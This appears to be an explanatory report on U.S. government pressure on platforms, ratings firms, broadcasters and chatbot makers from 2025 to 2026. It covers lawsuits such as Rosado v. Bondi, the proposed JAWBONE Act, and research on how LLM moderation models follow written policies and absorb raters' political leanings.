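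DiResta objects that no court ever found these facts. In an ordinary settlement, each side gives up something because it might lose, but she argues that both sides here wanted a court document that gave the same account of Biden. Missouri's attorney general announced that the decree "acknowledges" censorship of posts about Covid, the laptop and the 2020 election. The text describes this censorship only as something the plaintiffs alleged, and a separate clause states that the agreement is not an admission. The laptop and the 2020 election also predate Biden's presidency.

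DiResta is right about the legal status of the decrees, though she has a personal stake because two of the *Missouri* plaintiffs had also sued her. She goes too far in suggesting that the Supreme Court had found no attempt to threaten platforms. The Court held that the plaintiffs could not link their injuries to officials. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law, so its ruling neither proves the plaintiffs' account nor clears the officials.

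Regardless of who was right, the decrees will bind the winners of the 2028 and 2032 presidential elections, although a less friendly administration might never have signed them. A supporter of the plaintiffs would see that as the decrees' purpose. A critic could reply that one administration has used a friendly lawsuit to restrict the next, with nobody in court to argue the other side. That objection applies more strongly to the State Department, which gave up lawful activities, than to the CDC, which mostly promised not to do what *Bantam Books* already forbade.

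### Berenson's settlement

Alex Berenson's case had better evidence than *Missouri*, whose plaintiffs mostly lacked a link between officials and a named speaker. Berenson, a former *New York Times* reporter, wrote sceptically about Covid vaccines. At a meeting in April 2021, White House officials asked Twitter why he "hadn't been kicked off", according to records described in *Settlements-as-Spin* (DiResta, 2026).

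Twitter answered that Berenson had broken no rules and did not ban him until late August. By then Scott Gottlieb, a board member of the vaccine maker Pfizer who had left government in 2019, had complained about one of Berenson's tweets, which apparently became his fifth strike. Twitter reversed the ban in 2022. In 2025 a trial judge dismissed Berenson's claims against Gottlieb and Pfizer's chief executive, partly because the conspiracy law he sued under does not protect unvaccinated people as a class. The judge then dismissed his claims against the federal defendants because they had left office and the court had no remedy to order.

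While Berenson was appealing, the government settled with him for $150,000. The agreement of 11 May states that the government "did in fact violate the First Amendment" (Stieber, *US Government Settles With Former NYT Reporter in Censorship Case*, 2026). DiResta replies that this passage only repeats what Trump had declared in his 2025 order, and that the agreement elsewhere disclaims any admission. Berenson told The Federalist that the statement would help his remaining claims against Gottlieb and the Pfizer executive (*Covid Dissenter Alex Berenson's Free Speech Victory Might Be The First*, 2026). It seems unlikely to help much, because neither of them signed the agreement and it does not rebut the judge's reason for dismissing those claims.

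Damages for censorship by federal officials are almost impossible to win in court, so a judge would have been very unlikely to award Berenson what he received in the settlement. DiResta sees the settlement as a way to reward people whose grievances suit the president, although she notes that Berenson has sometimes criticised Trump. Whatever the motive, someone the current administration had silenced could not expect the same offer.

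### The suit nobody settled

The defendants in *Hines v. Stamos* wanted to win. In May 2023, Hines and Hoft sued the researchers behind the Election Integrity Partnership and a sister project on vaccine rumours, accusing them of mass surveillance and censorship. Judge Terry Doughty, who had issued the broad *Missouri* injunction in 2023, allowed the plaintiffs to collect evidence. Their lawyers at America First Legal celebrated the ruling in *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory, Atlantic Council*.

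On 1 July 2026 Doughty dismissed the suit for lack of standing. According to DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, the evidence showed that Hines's content appeared in one of the projects' case files, which an analyst had marked as out of scope, and that nobody had flagged any of her posts to a platform. It also showed that nineteen files involved Hoft's website, The Gateway Pundit, and that the researchers had sent some of them to platforms. According to the ruling, quoted in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, the platforms sometimes acted, sometimes found no violation, and sometimes had already labelled the post.

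The dismissal does not show how *Missouri* would have ended, because these defendants were private researchers and had none of the White House's power over Facebook. But they contested the case to the end, and even after collecting evidence the plaintiffs could not connect a single restriction to the defendants. Stanford spent millions of dollars on its defence, according to DiResta, and closed its Internet Observatory because of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. DiResta lost her job there. Doughty first barred the plaintiffs from suing again on the same claims, then changed his order without explanation to allow it.

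## Pressure on platforms, ratings firms and chatbots since 2025

In 2026, Attorney General Pamela Bondi accused Biden's officials of coercion while she was a defendant in a suit over the same kind of conduct. She and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had pressed Facebook over a group and Apple over an app, both about immigration officers. Other officials, meanwhile, were pushing companies to moderate less. Federal regulators investigated organisations that help advertisers avoid certain websites, and Missouri's attorney general demanded to know why chatbots had ranked President Trump below other presidents.

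### A Facebook group and a phone app

Kassandra Rosado of suburban Chicago created the Facebook group "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland" in January 2025. Members posted videos and information about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. In August 2025, Mark Hodges of Indiana released Eyes Up, an app that collects users' videos of ICE operations, through his company, Kreisau Group. Hodges says that the company vets each video before publishing it and that the app gives no live locations, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

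Around 2 October 2025, Apple removed Eyes Up and several similar apps from its App Store, including ICEBlock, which let users report where ICE officers were. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment* (2026), which reprints much of the later ruling, reports that Bondi told Fox News on 2 October that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so. Apple told Kreisau Group that it had received "information" from "law enforcement", and that Eyes Up broke a guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content".

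On 12 October the right-wing influencer Laura Loomer posted a link to Rosado's group and tagged Bondi and Noem. Facebook disabled the group about two days later, telling Rosado that the group had broken the Community Standards several times. Bondi announced that Facebook had acted "following outreach" from the Justice Department, and Noem thanked the department. Both said people were using the group to dox officers, or publish details that could help someone find or harass them. Meta said the group had violated its policy against coordinated harm.

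Rosado and Kreisau Group sued in February 2026. On 17 April, Judge Jorge Alonso of the federal trial court in Chicago ruled that they were entitled to a preliminary injunction.

### Linking the removals to officials

Under *Murthy*, Rosado and Kreisau Group had to show that officials, rather than the companies' own judgement, had probably caused the removals. The table compares their evidence with that of Jill Hines, the *Murthy* plaintiff who came closest to showing this.

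| Evidence | Hines | Rosado's group | Eyes Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's view before the pressure | Facebook was already reducing the reach of her pages | Out of thousands of posts, Facebook had removed five posts and comments, and had said they did not hurt the group | Apple had reviewed the app in August and approved it |
| An official's demand about this speaker | None found | Bondi described "outreach" about the group | Apple cited "law enforcement", but Bondi's stated demand was about ICEBlock |
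| Timing | Facebook deleted one group three months after a White House suggestion on a different point | Within about two days of Loomer's post | Around the day of Bondi's demand |
| Officials took credit | No | Yes | Yes, for "the ICEBlock apps" |

Alonso relied on the companies' earlier decisions, the timing and the officials' boasts. The earlier decisions show that both companies had reviewed the speech and accepted it. Facebook's policy was to disable a group if its moderator had written or approved the forbidden posts, not merely because a few members broke the rules. The timing shows that something changed both companies' minds in October, but not what, since Facebook might have reacted to Loomer's public post without hearing from any official. Bondi's announcement largely settles the cause, because she said her department had asked for the change.

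The evidence that government pressure led to app removals is weaker for Apple than for Facebook, because Apple may also have been responding to a shooting. On 24 September, a month after Apple approved Eyes Up, a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas, and two detainees died. A year later, Apple said it had removed ICEBlock and similar apps because the shooting raised fears for agents' safety (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents' safety*). But Apple included the Trump administration's concerns among those fears, so its account does not rule out government pressure.

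Biden's White House argued privately with Facebook for months about rules that applied to everyone, whereas Bondi and Noem pursued a few targets and boasted about the results the same day. If they had kept quiet, Rosado's only evidence would have been a form notice about the Community Standards, and Rosado would probably have failed for the same reason as Hines. The ruling therefore gives future officials a reason not to publicize such pressure.

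It would also do little for someone whose speech was removed by a classifier. Noem said that platforms "must be PROACTIVE" in stopping the doxxing of officers. A company could comply by training a model to detect posts that give officers' locations, and that model might disable hundreds of groups that no official had mentioned. Their owners could point to Noem's public demand, but not to an earlier review in their favour or an official's boast about their own group.

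A plaintiff must also show that a court order would help, a requirement that had defeated the plaintiffs in *Kennedy v. Biden*. Rosado and Kreisau Group had a stronger argument on this point because both companies hosting their speech had allowed it until October and might do so again, though neither company had to restore anything. In mid-November 2026, The Indianapolis Focal listed Google's app store and the Eyes Up website, but not Apple's store, as places to get the app.

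### Demands, safety and a settlement

Alonso also had to find that Bondi and Noem had made a threat. He was bound by the appeals court's decision in *Backpage*, and he thought the two officials, like Sheriff Dart with the card companies, had "demanded, rather than requested" and had hinted at prosecution. Bondi said that "we had Apple and Google take down the ICEBlock apps" and added that the government would not stop at arresting violent criminals in the streets. Noem wrote that the government would prosecute people who doxxed its agents.

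These hints of a threat are weaker than Sheriff Dart's letter. Noem threatened people who dox, which does not obviously include a platform. Bondi made her remark on 8 October, after Apple had removed the apps, so it cannot have caused the removal, though it might have discouraged Apple from restoring them. But Bondi ran the department that prosecutes federal crimes, whereas Dart could not prosecute anyone under the statute he cited. That power alone should not be enough to establish coercion, but Bondi herself used the word "demanding", and a company that gets a demand from the Attorney General can infer a threat.

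The government's justification was officer safety. Officials said the Dallas gunman had looked up apps that track ICE agents. Bondi said ICEBlock was "designed to put ICE agents at risk just for doing their jobs", according to The Blaze's *Obama judge rules Trump ban on ICE fighting apps unconstitutional*. A Homeland Security spokeswoman called such apps illegal. The concern is serious, and officials were free to show Apple evidence of danger and ask it to act. The First Amendment also allows the government to punish true threats, incitement to immediate violence and obstruction of officers.

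In court, though, the government never argued that the plaintiffs' content fell within any of these exceptions, as The Volokh Conspiracy points out. The safety argument is also much weaker for Eyes Up than for ICEBlock, because an archive of old videos is little use to someone planning an ambush. For Rosado's group, where members shared sightings, the argument's strength is somewhere in between.

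The parties could not agree on the wording of the injunction, so Alonso based it on the *Backpage* order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) forbids the officials and their staff from taking any action, "formal or informal", to demand that Facebook suppress Rosado's group or that Apple suppress Eyes Up, or to pressure either company to do so. It also gave them seven days to notify both companies, including each person they had contacted about the removals. Like the *Missouri* decree, the order protects only the named speakers, but unlike the decree it covers demands as well as threats.

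Alonso refused to dismiss the case in August 2026, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi* shows no appeal up to late October. Both plaintiffs were represented by FIRE, the free-speech group that had welcomed the first ruling against Biden's officials. FIRE's *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app* reports that the government agreed on 12 November to make the injunction permanent. The settlement came eight days before the deadline for collecting evidence, so no trial established what officials had told the two companies in private.

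In *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*, the media-law scholar Clay Calvert (2026) called this a form of jawboning that Trump had condemned in his inauguration-day order. The Washington Times (2026) described the ruling as a "striking mirror image" of the suit against the Biden administration. The two governments gave similar reasons. Biden's officials believed posts about vaccines were causing deaths, and Trump's believed posts about ICE were endangering agents.

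The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* summarises a separate suit in Washington by ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron. The government argues that nobody made a threat and that Aaron cannot separate the effect of officials' criticism from Apple's own reasons for removing the app. Aaron replies that Bondi took credit for the removal, and that he gave up plans for an Android version after four officials said publicly that he was under investigation. The docket showed no decision by mid-November 2026. Unlike Kreisau Group, Aaron can point to an explicit demand from Bondi about his own app, but the safety argument against him is stronger.

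### Advertisers, Media Matters and NewsGuard

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition and consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" in February 2025 under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Its main reasons were that a platform that breaks its own published rules when it removes posts may be deceiving its users, and that platforms that all moderate the same way may be colluding or may face too little competition. The FTC also investigated whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott certain sites.

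Suppose four agencies buy most of a country's online advertising and agree to use one list of sites to avoid. A site on the list loses most of its income, even if one of the four would have been willing to advertise there. Competition law can forbid that agreement. If each agency separately chooses the same list because its clients don't want their ads beside conspiracy theories, the site has lost customers without any collusion.

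The First Amendment complicates even the first case. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who wanted political change. In 1990 it refused to protect lawyers who had boycotted court-appointed work to get higher fees. An advertisers' boycott could resemble either, depending on whether the advertisers acted on principle or for commercial advantage.

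The FTC's inquiry soon reached organisations that publish research and ratings. Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, had reported in 2023 that X was showing big brands' ads beside pro-Nazi posts, and several advertisers left. In May 2025 the FTC sent the group a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the agency wanted Media Matters' communications about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation. It also wanted the group's studies of social media advertising, the "data sets and code" needed to replicate them, and its budgets.

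Media Matters sued the FTC for retaliation. A retaliation plaintiff must show protected speech, an official action that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and a causal link between the two. The dispute was over the FTC's motive. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* says that Ferguson and others had publicly described their targets as "leftists" trying to silence conservatives. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan granted a preliminary injunction in August 2025, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation".

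Two months later the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending the injunction. The law blog *Notice & Comment* explains that a recipient must normally wait for an agency to enforce a demand before challenging it, but the majority relied on earlier decisions that allow some First Amendment challenges sooner. Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* reports that Judge Justin Walker dissented, calling the evidence of retaliation "sparse". The FTC had warned that such injunctions could damage government investigations generally. The worry is reasonable, because any organisation with political opinions could call an investigation of it retaliation. Judges can address it by requiring evidence of motive, though Walker and the majority disagreed about how much evidence there was.

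The appeals court had not ruled in full on the injunction when, on 16 April 2026, the FTC withdrew its demand and asked to drop its appeal. The agency said that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters at first planned to object, accusing the FTC of avoiding an adverse decision, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Soon afterwards the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre in a subpoena dispute with a Democratic attorney general. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reports that Media Matters argued the ruling supported its own right to sue early. The ruling might therefore also protect a progressive group from a Republican agency.

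NewsGuard, which scores news sites for reliability, has done less well. The FTC sent it a demand too, and attached conditions to the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG that, NewsGuard says, bar them from doing business with it (Koenig, *News-Rating Biz Escalates Fight Against 'Retaliatory' FTC Deal*, 2026). When NewsGuard asked the FTC to cancel the demand, the agency rejected its claim of retaliation. In court, the FTC said that it was investigating collusion in digital advertising and that NewsGuard had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks (Foretek, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*, 2026).

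NewsGuard sued in February 2026, again represented by FIRE. The FTC then withdrew this demand too, because of a settlement. Judge Dabney Friedrich, who is also hearing the ICEBlock case, refused an injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports. NewsGuard appealed at once. In June it told the appeals court that the investigation was restricting its journalism by imposing costs on it, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026).

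Friedrich's ruling did not decide whether the FTC had retaliated, but it suggests how an agency can do damage and avoid a judgment. An organisation that spends a year and a large part of its budget answering a demand does not get the money back when the agency withdraws the demand, and a court may then see no urgent need for an injunction. The merger condition is different because it outlasts the demand. NewsGuard's position on that condition resembles the NRA's in *Vullo*. In both cases, a regulator with power over a speaker's business partners has allegedly used it to cut the speaker off. The FTC can answer that a public, written condition that the companies accepted is not a veiled threat. That openness makes the condition easier to challenge, but it does not make a condition aimed at a viewpoint lawful.

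Judges have also questioned similar government actions. In May 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg paused FTC investigations of two medical groups that support gender-affirming care, finding that the FTC had probably acted in retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026). In July a judge in Washington temporarily blocked a State Department policy against "censorship". Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that the policy had probably targeted people for protected opinions and for working on content moderation.

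### Broadcasters

Broadcasters are easier to pressure because they need a licence from the FCC. In September 2025 FCC chairman Brendan Carr objected to remarks by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr told a podcaster that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way", and that there would be more work for the FCC if companies did not act on Kimmel. Within hours Nexstar, a station owner that needed FCC approval for a $6.2 billion merger, said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme, and ABC suspended it. ABC brought it back six days later after a public outcry.

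Carr said that licence holders must serve the public interest and that local stations should be free to refuse a network's programmes. Both points are correct, but neither is a reason for the regulator to mention one comedian. ABC did not sue, so no court considered whether Carr had made a threat.

The FCC has also sought to add viewpoints. In July 2025 it approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS, after Skydance promised a diversity of viewpoints and an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. A regulator has more legal room to ask for this in broadcasting than elsewhere. In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court let the FCC require stations to carry replies and cover both sides of public issues, because frequencies were scarce. The FCC dropped its general rule requiring balance in 1987, and the Court has refused to extend *Red Lion* to newspapers or the internet.

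### A ranking of five presidents

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about their chatbots. His office was one of the plaintiffs that had accused Biden's officials of coercing platforms. Bailey relied on a test in which six chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and three put Trump last. He demanded internal records about how the companies select or suppress material to produce a "curated" response, and suggested that they might lose their protection under Section 230.

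Bailey justified the letters as consumer protection. If a company sells a chatbot as a neutral source of facts and secretly designs it to favour one party, its customers have a fair complaint. He thought the ranking ignored Trump's Jewish relatives, his decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem and the agreements he brokered between Israel and Arab states.

There is no correct ranking of the presidents. One person may give most weight to support for Israel and another to a president's dealings with extremists at home, and neither is making a factual error. Critics noted that Microsoft's Copilot, one of the four chatbots Bailey complained about, had declined to rank the presidents. Agreement among the other three does not show that anyone rigged them, because models trained on much the same text can give the same answer without an engineer choosing it.

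A company that wanted to satisfy Bailey could retrain its model or add an instruction about presidents, but refusing all such questions would be cheaper and safer. Users would then lose favourable answers as well as unfavourable ones, just as radio listeners lost songs the FCC had never listed.

Under *Vullo*, the letters look risky for the state because Bailey had the power to sue, set out possible violations and objected to a political opinion. If a judge doubted that a chatbot's output is anyone's speech, the companies could also rely on their users' right to receive information. No court is known to have ruled on the letters, and Bailey left for a senior post at the FBI that September. Trump had signed the order on "woke AI" in July, after the letters were sent. It uses federal purchasing instead of consumer law.

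State officials of both parties have also pressed AI companies over harm to users. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general warned the companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, such as those that encourage a vulnerable person's false beliefs, and they too threatened to enforce the law. But a rule about foreseeable harm to users can be neutral between opinions, unlike a complaint that a chatbot ranks one politician too low.

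### Pressure to carry speech

A company should have much the same legal protection against pressure to carry speech as against pressure to remove it. This follows from *Moody* if officials may not use threats to obtain what a state may not order. *Vullo* fits imperfectly because it concerned threats meant to "punish or suppress" speech, and a post that stays up has not been suppressed. A judge could treat the platform's removal decision as the suppressed speech, or decide the case under the rules on compelled speech. Courts have rarely had to choose between these approaches.

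The larger difference is that only the platform can sue. Users whose posts stay up have lost nothing, and readers have no constitutional right to a well-moderated feed. The platform, however, might prefer to give in to keep the official happy.

Something like this may have happened when Meta raised its thresholds in January 2025. When reporters asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his past threats, he answered "Probably". Zuckerberg presented the change as a return to free expression, and Meta had evidence that its filters made too many mistakes. Meta never sued over the threats. If it had, a court would first have had to decide whether they counted as the government's, since Trump was still two weeks from taking office.

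Government pressure for less moderation is easier to challenge in court when it falls on someone who advises the platform or its advertisers. NewsGuard's ratings and Media Matters' reports are speech. When the FTC's action makes the ratings firm lose customers because of its opinions, that is an ordinary suppression case, even though an official who wants conservative sites to keep their advertisements may see the action as opening up speech. The same would be true if a regulator threatened the customers of a firm selling moderation classifiers because the firm's model flagged too many posts from one party.

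The FTC's stated reasons still have some merit. A platform's promise to remove posts only under its published rules is a factual one, so an agency can enforce it regardless of which side benefits. A promise to be "fair" is much vaguer, and an official who decides what counts as fair is soon deciding which opinions the platform should carry.

### The JAWBONE Act

On 11 June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the *Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression Act* (2026), or JAWBONE Act. In *Wyden, Cruz Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, published by Wyden's office, Cruz accused Biden's officials of using CISA, the agency that had forwarded election posts, against people who spoke out on vaccine mandates and elections. Wyden accused Trump of threatening cable companies over late-night shows. Cruz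 had also criticised Carr over Kimmel.

People whom federal officials silence can seldom claim damages. The proposed JAWBONE Act would let people sue a federal agency or employee for damages over such pressure, whether or not it worked, according to Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026). Agencies would also have to give Congress certain communications with companies. The bill states that "not all government communication to a private speech platform is coercive". The industry group NetChoice supports the bill and expects it to protect AI developers as well as platforms and broadcasters.

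If the *Murthy* plaintiffs had sued for damages, they would not have had to prove a risk of future harm, but they would still have had to link a particular restriction to officials. Congress cannot remove that requirement just by making failed threats unlawful, because federal courts can hear only cases brought by plaintiffs who have suffered a real injury. If a platform ignores a threat and leaves a post up, the post's author may have no injury to sue over. The best plaintiff would then be the company, which has the most reason to stay quiet.

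The reporting duty might matter more than the right to sue, because regular reports to Congress could reveal messages like the White House's emails to Facebook without a lawsuit or a subpoena. However, a user whose post disappeared would still have to learn of those messages, and an official could avoid leaving a written record by telephoning the platform.

Supporters include FIRE and the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose policy director stressed that officials would stay free to "speak, persuade, inform the public, and enforce the law". The main objection to the bill is that officials might not feel free to do so. A CDC scientist who could be sued personally might decide not to tell a platform that a rumour is false, even though the law would allow it. The State Department reacted similarly in 2023, when it cancelled a meeting with Facebook after the first *Missouri* injunction. Claims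 against agencies carry less of this risk than claims against individual employees. Plaintiffs would often do better to sue the agency anyway, because qualified immunity, which defeated the NRA's claim, protects individuals and not agencies.

Others may find the bill too weak. Rosado ran a free group and would struggle to put a dollar value on its loss, so damages might be too small to deter a cabinet secretary. The Desk's *Bipartisan bill introduced to thwart FCC censorship of free speech* (2026) describes the targets as federal officials and government agencies. If that means only federal agencies, the bill would not cover Bailey's letters, though people can already sue state officials under an older law. The sponsors also speak of coerced "censorship", which may not cover an official who threatens a platform into carrying a post. Calvert supports the bill but calls it only a "sensible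 start" in *The JAWBONE Act* (2026).

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

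## How moderation models take on a client's values, 2022 to 2026

Changing the standard a moderation model applies used to require thousands of new labels and another round of training. It can now take a single edit to a written policy. This makes it easier for a client to impose its own standard, whether the client is a platform that buys the model or a government that supplies the policy. The model's verdicts also depend on the people who labelled its training examples, the company that built it and the texts it learned from, so it is not neutral even before a client supplies a policy.

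### From labelled examples to a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an older classifier infers the policy it enforces from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common, without being given the policy itself. If a platform decides to allow personal stories about vaccine side effects, its staff have to find and relabel the affected examples, retrain the model and check that it still works on everything else. This takes time and involves many people who may ask why the standard is changing.

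Newer systems can take the policy as an input. OpenAI released one of them, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025 for anyone to download, run and modify. It works in four steps:

1. The client writes a policy that defines violations and exceptions.
2. Software gives the model the policy as its standing instructions, followed by the post. A version described on Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* also tells the model to end its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".
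3. The model writes out its reasoning about the policy and the post, then gives a verdict.
4. The client decides what to do with the verdict, such as removing the post or sending it to a reviewer.

To change the standard, the client edits the text in step 1, and the new text applies to the next post. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool this way, often launching a product under strict policies and adjusting them as it learns more about the risks. Labelled examples still matter, because OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. But the examples now teach the model how to apply a policy, so a client doesn't have to replace them for every new rule.

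In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16 percent of its total computing on this reasoning. For subjects such as self-harm, a small, fast classifier first picks out the content that the slower model will review. A platform that copies this arrangement still depends partly on an old-style classifier, and a stricter policy will not catch posts that the classifier never passes on.

Platforms are moving to language models. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) links the shift to the retirement of Perspective API, a Google tool that many platforms used to score comments for toxicity.

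### How well a model follows its policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes. The company's *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025) reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, when given several policies at once, labelled 46.3 percent of the test inputs correctly under all of them. This measure is harsh because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that was right 90 percent of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would score only 48 percent. On an older set of moderation examples, the larger model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.9 percent. OpenAI also warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

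*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more complicated policies. It paired each of 1,000 AI-written conversations between users and chatbots with three policies and asked models to list every rule the conversation broke. The table shows how often two of the models got the whole list right.

| Type of policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
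| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% |
| Similar rules in an invented terminology | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The safeguard model struggled mainly with combining rules. Its score in the middle row rose from 2.0 to 42.3 percent when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the parts of the policy that affected it. Models also made mistakes that matter for political speech. Some models matched a keyword without checking whether the speaker was endorsing or denying a claim, and some applied exceptions that did not fit.

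Chatbot conversations differ from social media posts, but platforms' policies also contain many exceptions. Suppose an official persuades a platform to ban a false vaccine claim, and the platform's lawyers exempt satire, news reports and personal experience. If the platform's moderation model enforces the ban but often misses the exemptions, the platform will remove posts that its own policy protects.

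### When the model does not follow a change

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Turk, 2026) argues that a policy supplied as a prompt cannot fully govern a model's behaviour. One way to test this is to delete a rule and see whether the verdict changes. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took content that broke a policy and deleted only the rules it broke. The content was then acceptable, so a model that followed the policy should have called it safe.

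A small general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdict in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to enforce custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36 percent. Reordering the rules alone also lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 percent.

When the researchers deleted the entire policy, the models called nearly everything safe. This makes it less clear that DynaGuard was enforcing values from its training, because a model that had simply learned that certain content is bad should have kept flagging it. Perhaps any list of rules makes these models more likely to report a violation. Whatever the cause, a platform that drops a rule, including one it adopted under pressure, cannot assume that its model has stopped enforcing it.

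Chance and Chang tested the opposite change, adding an exception. They used 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The researchers added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, saying that reclaimed uses were not violations. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because the model had become more lenient overall, an effect closer to raising the threshold for a violation than to adding an exception.

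Five other models received written definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use instead. The definitions raised the F1 scores of three models and lowered those of two, Llama 3 and WildChat. WildGuard, another moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use, and its policy can't be changed through the prompt. Its developers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, so moderating a platform's posts would be outside its intended use.

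Developers can train a model to follow a policy's text more closely. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a model on policies that contradict one another. For a single subject, they wrote up to 25 versions of a policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict, and labelled the same posts under each. A post could break one version and comply with another, so the model had to read the policy to do well. On the developers' own hate-speech test, the model's F1 score was 91 percent, compared with 87 percent for GPT-4o, a far larger model. On harassment, it scored only 73 percent.

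This method requires policies that different people apply almost identically. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true. This excludes most misinformation, which was the subject of much of the pressure in *Missouri v. Biden*. Where the method does work, it could strengthen a client's influence, because a model trained to set aside its maker's standards will apply a government's policy just as it would a platform's.

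### The people who supply the labels

Raters' labels vary with their politics. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that more conservative raters tended to judge posts in African American English as more racist. They also gave significantly higher racism scores to posts containing a reclaimed form of the n-word. Chance and Chang found that today's models do worst on reclaimed uses of the word, where nearly all the models agreed with Black raters no better than chance. The two findings are consistent, but Chance and Chang could not establish whether labels caused the models' failure.

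Differences among raters can carry over into the models trained on their labels. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) describes earlier work in which classifiers performed differently depending on the gender, first language, age or education of the people who had labelled their training data. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) trained separate models on labels that Republicans, Democrats and independents had given to responses to news about LGBTQ+ people. The models disagreed less than the human raters did, but still reproduced some of the political split.

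The same researchers tested models without any of this training. The models matched Democrats' and independents' labels about equally well and Republicans' labels less well on every measure. This is evidence that the models lean politically on this subject, but it doesn't show which raters were right. A platform that wanted to correct the lean would have to decide whose labels to match, and an official could press for either answer. The WiseDex team's plan for juries with members of both parties was one attempt to make that choice openly.

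### Seven systems and the same sentences

A client that writes no policy gets its supplier's standard, and suppliers differ widely. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. They combined each group with the same set of hostile phrases, so a system's average scores for two groups would differ only because of the group named. They deliberately supplied no definition of hate speech.

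The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for hostile sentences about two groups. It omits Mistral Large, which often refused to give scores.

| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
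| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

A score of 0.6 may mean different things in different systems, so the last column is a better guide than the scores. OpenAI's large difference reflects its published definition of hate, which covers religion but does not list political opinion. A conservative might instead cite the difference as proof that OpenAI's moderation service is not biased against Christians, and a progressive might call it bias against the left. Protecting religion but not ideology is still a value judgement, and a platform that buys the service adopts it.

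The systems also scored praise differently. For positive sentences about "alt-right members", Mistral's service gave an average score of 0.957 and GPT-4o gave zero. The Mistral service's scores seem to have depended on the group's name, and GPT-4o's on how the sentence described the group.

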